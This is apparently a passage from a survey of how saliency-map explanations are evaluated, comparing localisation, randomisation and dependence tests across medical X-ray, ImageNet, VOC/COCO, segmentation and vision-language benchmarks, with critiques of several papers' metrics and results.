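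The localisation scores measure only how much a map overlaps the marked region. Arun and colleagues acknowledge that chest tubes, low lung volumes and signs of a portable X-ray machine can help a classifier even when they lie outside that region. They did not cover these features to see whether the output changed, so the low scores don't show how much of the error comes from the maps. Still, most of these maps give a doctor no better guide to the disease than the average region, which is the same for every patient.

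### Radiologists as the benchmark

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta et al., 2022) compared seven saliency methods, across three network designs, with outlines that radiologists drew for ten kinds of abnormality. It scored the methods by IoU and by the pointing game's hit rate. Grad-CAM generally localised best, but all seven methods did significantly worse than a radiologist scored in the same way. Grad-CAM fell furthest behind the radiologist on abnormalities that were small or had complex shapes, as one would expect from its coarse maps.

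They also found that Grad-CAM localised better when the network was more confident, as Arras and colleagues had found with other methods. Some of the misses on X-rays where the network was less confident may therefore come from the network rather than the map. These scores cannot confirm this because, like the earlier ones, they measure only overlap.

Venkatesh, Mutasa and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations*, applied criteria like those of Arun and colleagues to X-rays of the arm and shoulder. Three specialist radiologists agreed on boxes around fractures, implants and arthritis. Five of six methods passed the test of sensitivity to the weights: Gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM and XRAI, which had failed on both chest collections. These five still localised the marked regions less well than the average radiologist,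 with AUPRC ranging from 0.438 for SmoothGrad to 0.590 for XRAI, compared with 0.816 for the radiologist.

In three-dimensional scans, a map can also miss the right slice. For *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist rated 150 Grad-CAM maps from a 3D ResNet without knowing which model had produced them. He judged that 37 highlighted the slice containing the lesion and none pointed accurately to its core. Like the overlap scores, these ratings measure only agreement with a person.

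### Boxes around objects in photographs

Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, evaluated their own method, information bottleneck attribution, by running three tests on the same networks: the parameter randomisation test, a box test and a test of dependence. The method replaces as much of a hidden layer's activity with noise as it can while the network still recognises the class. If it can replace all of a region's activity with noise, the network doesn't need that region to recognise the class.

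They point out that if an image contains two objects of the class, either may be enough for the prediction, and the method may discard the evidence from one of them. An object with a score of zero therefore wasn't needed, but the model may still have used it. When either object is enough, occlusion gives both a score of zero, while this method could give all the credit to one.

The box test scored rank accuracy on 11,849 ImageNet photographs whose boxes cover less than a third of the image. The test of dependence replaced image tiles with a constant value, once from most to least relevant and once in reverse, and measured the area between the two output curves. The table gives the results for some of the methods.

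| Method | Map after randomisation | Box score, VGG-16 | Box score, ResNet-50 | Dependence, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information bottleneck | changes | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| SmoothGrad | changes | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Integrated Gradients | changes | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Guided Backpropagation | stays similar | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| LRP, variant with the best box score | stays similar | 0.44 | not tested | not tested |
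| Random map | not tested | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.00 |

The information bottleneck method responds to the model's weights and also localises well. But on VGG-16, the LRP variant that barely changed when the weights were randomised had a higher box score than every other established method, including the two in the table that passed the sanity check.

On ResNet-50, the box test and the test of dependence rank the methods almost identically. The comparison covers a random map, nine versions of established methods and one version of the information bottleneck, and only SmoothGrad and Guided Backpropagation swap places. This supports the argument in *Ablation Path Saliency* that classifiers rely largely on the labelled objects, at least for ImageNet photographs. The two rankings agree less well on VGG-16, so the match may not hold for a new network.

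Schulz and colleagues also tried attribution mass but rejected it because the plain Gradient method came first on ResNet-50. Gradient's rank accuracy was only 0.26, but a few pixels with extreme scores were enough to put it first by attribution mass.

### VOC and COCO

PASCAL VOC and COCO are better suited than ImageNet to testing attribution on images with several objects, because their photographs show everyday scenes and people have outlined every labelled object. The pointing game also has a "difficult" subset of these images, in which the target is small and at least one other class of object is present, so pointing at the centre works poorly.

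*Saliency-Bench* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) includes one collection from each source. The VOC collection has 4,318 images in 20 classes, and the target is the outline of the labelled class only. The COCO collection has 5,000 photographs of a man or a woman and excludes pictures of several people. Other objects may still appear, but the network only has to classify the person. The table gives the results for ResNet-18. IoU and pointing-game hits measure overlap, and the area under the insertion curve measures dependence.

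| Method | VOC: IoU | VOC: hits | VOC: insertion | COCO: IoU | COCO: hits | COCO: insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.66 | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.66 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Occlusion | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.68 |
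| RISE | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.85 |

On the COCO photographs, Integrated Gradients has the highest IoU before rounding but the lowest insertion score, while Grad-CAM has one of the lowest IoUs and a much higher insertion score. The pixels that Grad-CAM selects match the marked person less well than those Integrated Gradients selects, but they raise the network's confidence sooner.

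The VOC figures are hard to reconcile. An IoU of 0.50 means that at least half of the pixels a map selects lie on the target, because the combined area in the IoU formula is at least as large as the selection. A random pixel from Grad-CAM's selection should therefore hit the target at least half the time on average, yet the map's brightest pixel does so only 22% of the time. All six methods show the same conflict on both ResNet-18 and VGG-19. One possible cause is that the software averaged in the overlap for the background, as some segmentation scores do, although the paper's formula does not. Until someone resolves this, the VOC results are weak evidence about how often these methods find the right object.

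The paper's recommendation of Grad-CAM for medical images also conflicts with its results. Grad-CAM has the lowest IoU of the six methods on lung nodules and on pancreatic tumours, with both networks.

*Saliency-Bench* also scores the attention weights of ViT-B/16, which record how strongly the transformer's image patches draw on one another. These weights are the same for every class, so they cannot highlight the dog for "dog" and the cat for "cat". On VOC they still reach 0.51 for IoU, 0.32 for hits and 0.72 for insertion, close to the best methods on ResNet-18. Because the networks differ, this only weakly suggests that the VOC collection does little to test whether a map selects one object among several.

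### Segmentation networks

A segmentation network labels every pixel of an image, so a map can explain one object's region instead of one label for the whole picture. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (Sakib, Aranya and colleagues, 2026) tests such maps with three networks on VOC and SBD, another collection with outlined objects. The target in each image is the object class with the most pixels.

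Their test covers the highest-scoring fifth of the pixels inside the target's outline, and separately the highest-scoring fifth outside it. Let $s$ be the average probability of the target class inside the outline, and let $s_{\text{in}}$ and $s_{\text{out}}$ be its values after each change. They calculate

$$D_{\text{in}}=\frac{s-s_{\text{in}}}{s},\qquad D_{\text{out}}=\frac{s-s_{\text{out}}}{s},\qquad \text{leakage}=\frac{|D_{\text{out}}|}{|D_{\text{in}}|}$$

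apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero. For example, if the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.2 after the inside change and to 0.6 after the outside change, the drops are 0.75 and 0.25 and the leakage is 0.33.

Both drops measure how much the network depends on the covered pixels, which overlap scores cannot do. But the leakage measure treats the network's dependence on outside pixels as a fault of the map. If the network uses the tracks to label a train, a faithful map should rank the tracks first among the outside pixels, which raises $D_{\text{out}}$. A map that ranked irrelevant sky first would have a $D_{\text{out}}$ near zero and appear free of leakage.

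The measure also doesn't account for how much of the attribution lies outside the target. It takes the top fifth of each area separately, so multiplying every score outside the target by 1,000 would not change the result, even though almost all of the attribution would then be on the wrong objects. Attribution mass would reflect that change.

Covering a target's surroundings can strongly change a network's confidence in the target. For a method that multiplies each feature by its own gradient, as HiResCAM does, the average size of $D_{\text{out}}$ on VOC was about 0.12 and 0.27 on two networks but 2.57 on the third, DeepLabV3. A probability cannot fall below zero, so a drop cannot exceed 1. The large value must come from images in which covering the surroundings made the network more confident about the target, for example by raising its probability from 0.10 to 0.36. Other objects in those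 images may have counted as evidence against the target, or the network may have reacted to the altered image itself.

Of the four methods, one that covers cells of a grid and records the change in $s$ did best on $D_{\text{in}}$ and had the smallest $D_{\text{out}}$. This method has an advantage because it builds its maps with nearly the same operation that the test evaluates. Sakib and colleagues' own method combines the grid method with the gradient method, and had a higher $D_{\text{in}}$ than the gradient method in all 17 runs. When they restored pixels to a blank image instead, a segmentation version of Grad-CAM came first, so the best method again depends on the direction of the test.

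### Vision-language models and detectors

With a vision-language model, the user can name the target in words. *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution* (Wang, Rudner and Wilson, 2023) adapts the information bottleneck to CLIP, an OpenAI model that measures how well a picture matches a text. The method keeps the image features that carry information about the text and replaces the rest with noise. In example pictures with several objects, the highlighted area moves when the text changes. Randomising CLIP's weights also changes the maps, which Wang and colleagues report as passing the sanity check.

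On chest X-rays paired with descriptions of the findings, the maps had an average IoU of only 22.6% with the marked boxes, compared with 21.6% for Gradient and 5.6% for Grad-CAM. Wang, Rudner and Wilson note that a box includes area outside the outline of a finding, and that even a perfect map can score low if the model has learned only a rough link between X-rays and text.

They therefore added tests of whether the model depends on the highlighted pixels. In one, they replaced the highest-scoring quarter of each X-ray with average values, trained the model further on these images, and measured how much worse it did on intact ones. Its loss rose by 38.7% with their maps and by 25.5% with Gradient's, although the two methods were almost equal on the boxes. The pixels removed using their maps therefore held more information useful for learning the task. Because the model keeps learning during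 the test, the result is weaker evidence about which pixels the original model used.

Padmanabhan and colleagues ran randomisation tests for object detectors. In *PhaseWin*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test dependence instead. They explain object detections, objects that a phrase refers to, and image captions, using models such as Grounding DINO, Florence-2 and Qwen-2.5-VL on COCO and other datasets.

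PhaseWin divides an image into regions and searches for an order of importance. Let $U$ be the set of all regions and $G(X)$ the model's response for the named target when only the regions in $X$ are visible. The search looks for regions that increase

$$F(X)=G(X)+G(U)-G(U\setminus X)$$

The search gives high scores to regions that produce the response by themselves and regions whose removal destroys it. An ordinary greedy search tests every remaining region at each step, which takes 1,275 tests for 50 regions. PhaseWin discards unpromising regions early, so the number of tests grows in proportion to the number of regions. Gu and colleagues report that PhaseWin is almost as faithful as the greedy search and better than all the other kinds of methods they tried.

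They measure faithfulness by insertion and deletion, so the results show how much the model depends on the regions, not how well the regions overlap with an outline. The search optimises something close to this measure, so high scores are likely. The measure also has the weaknesses of insertion and deletion tests when objects interact. In the baseball scene, where the network uses the glove because a hitter is present, $F$ is 1 for the glove, 1 for the bat and 0 for the hitter. The glove scores 1 because removing it changes the network's response, and the bat scores 1 because it produces a response on its own. The search therefore does not favour the glove over the bat, and either order gives the same difference between the insertion and deletion scores.
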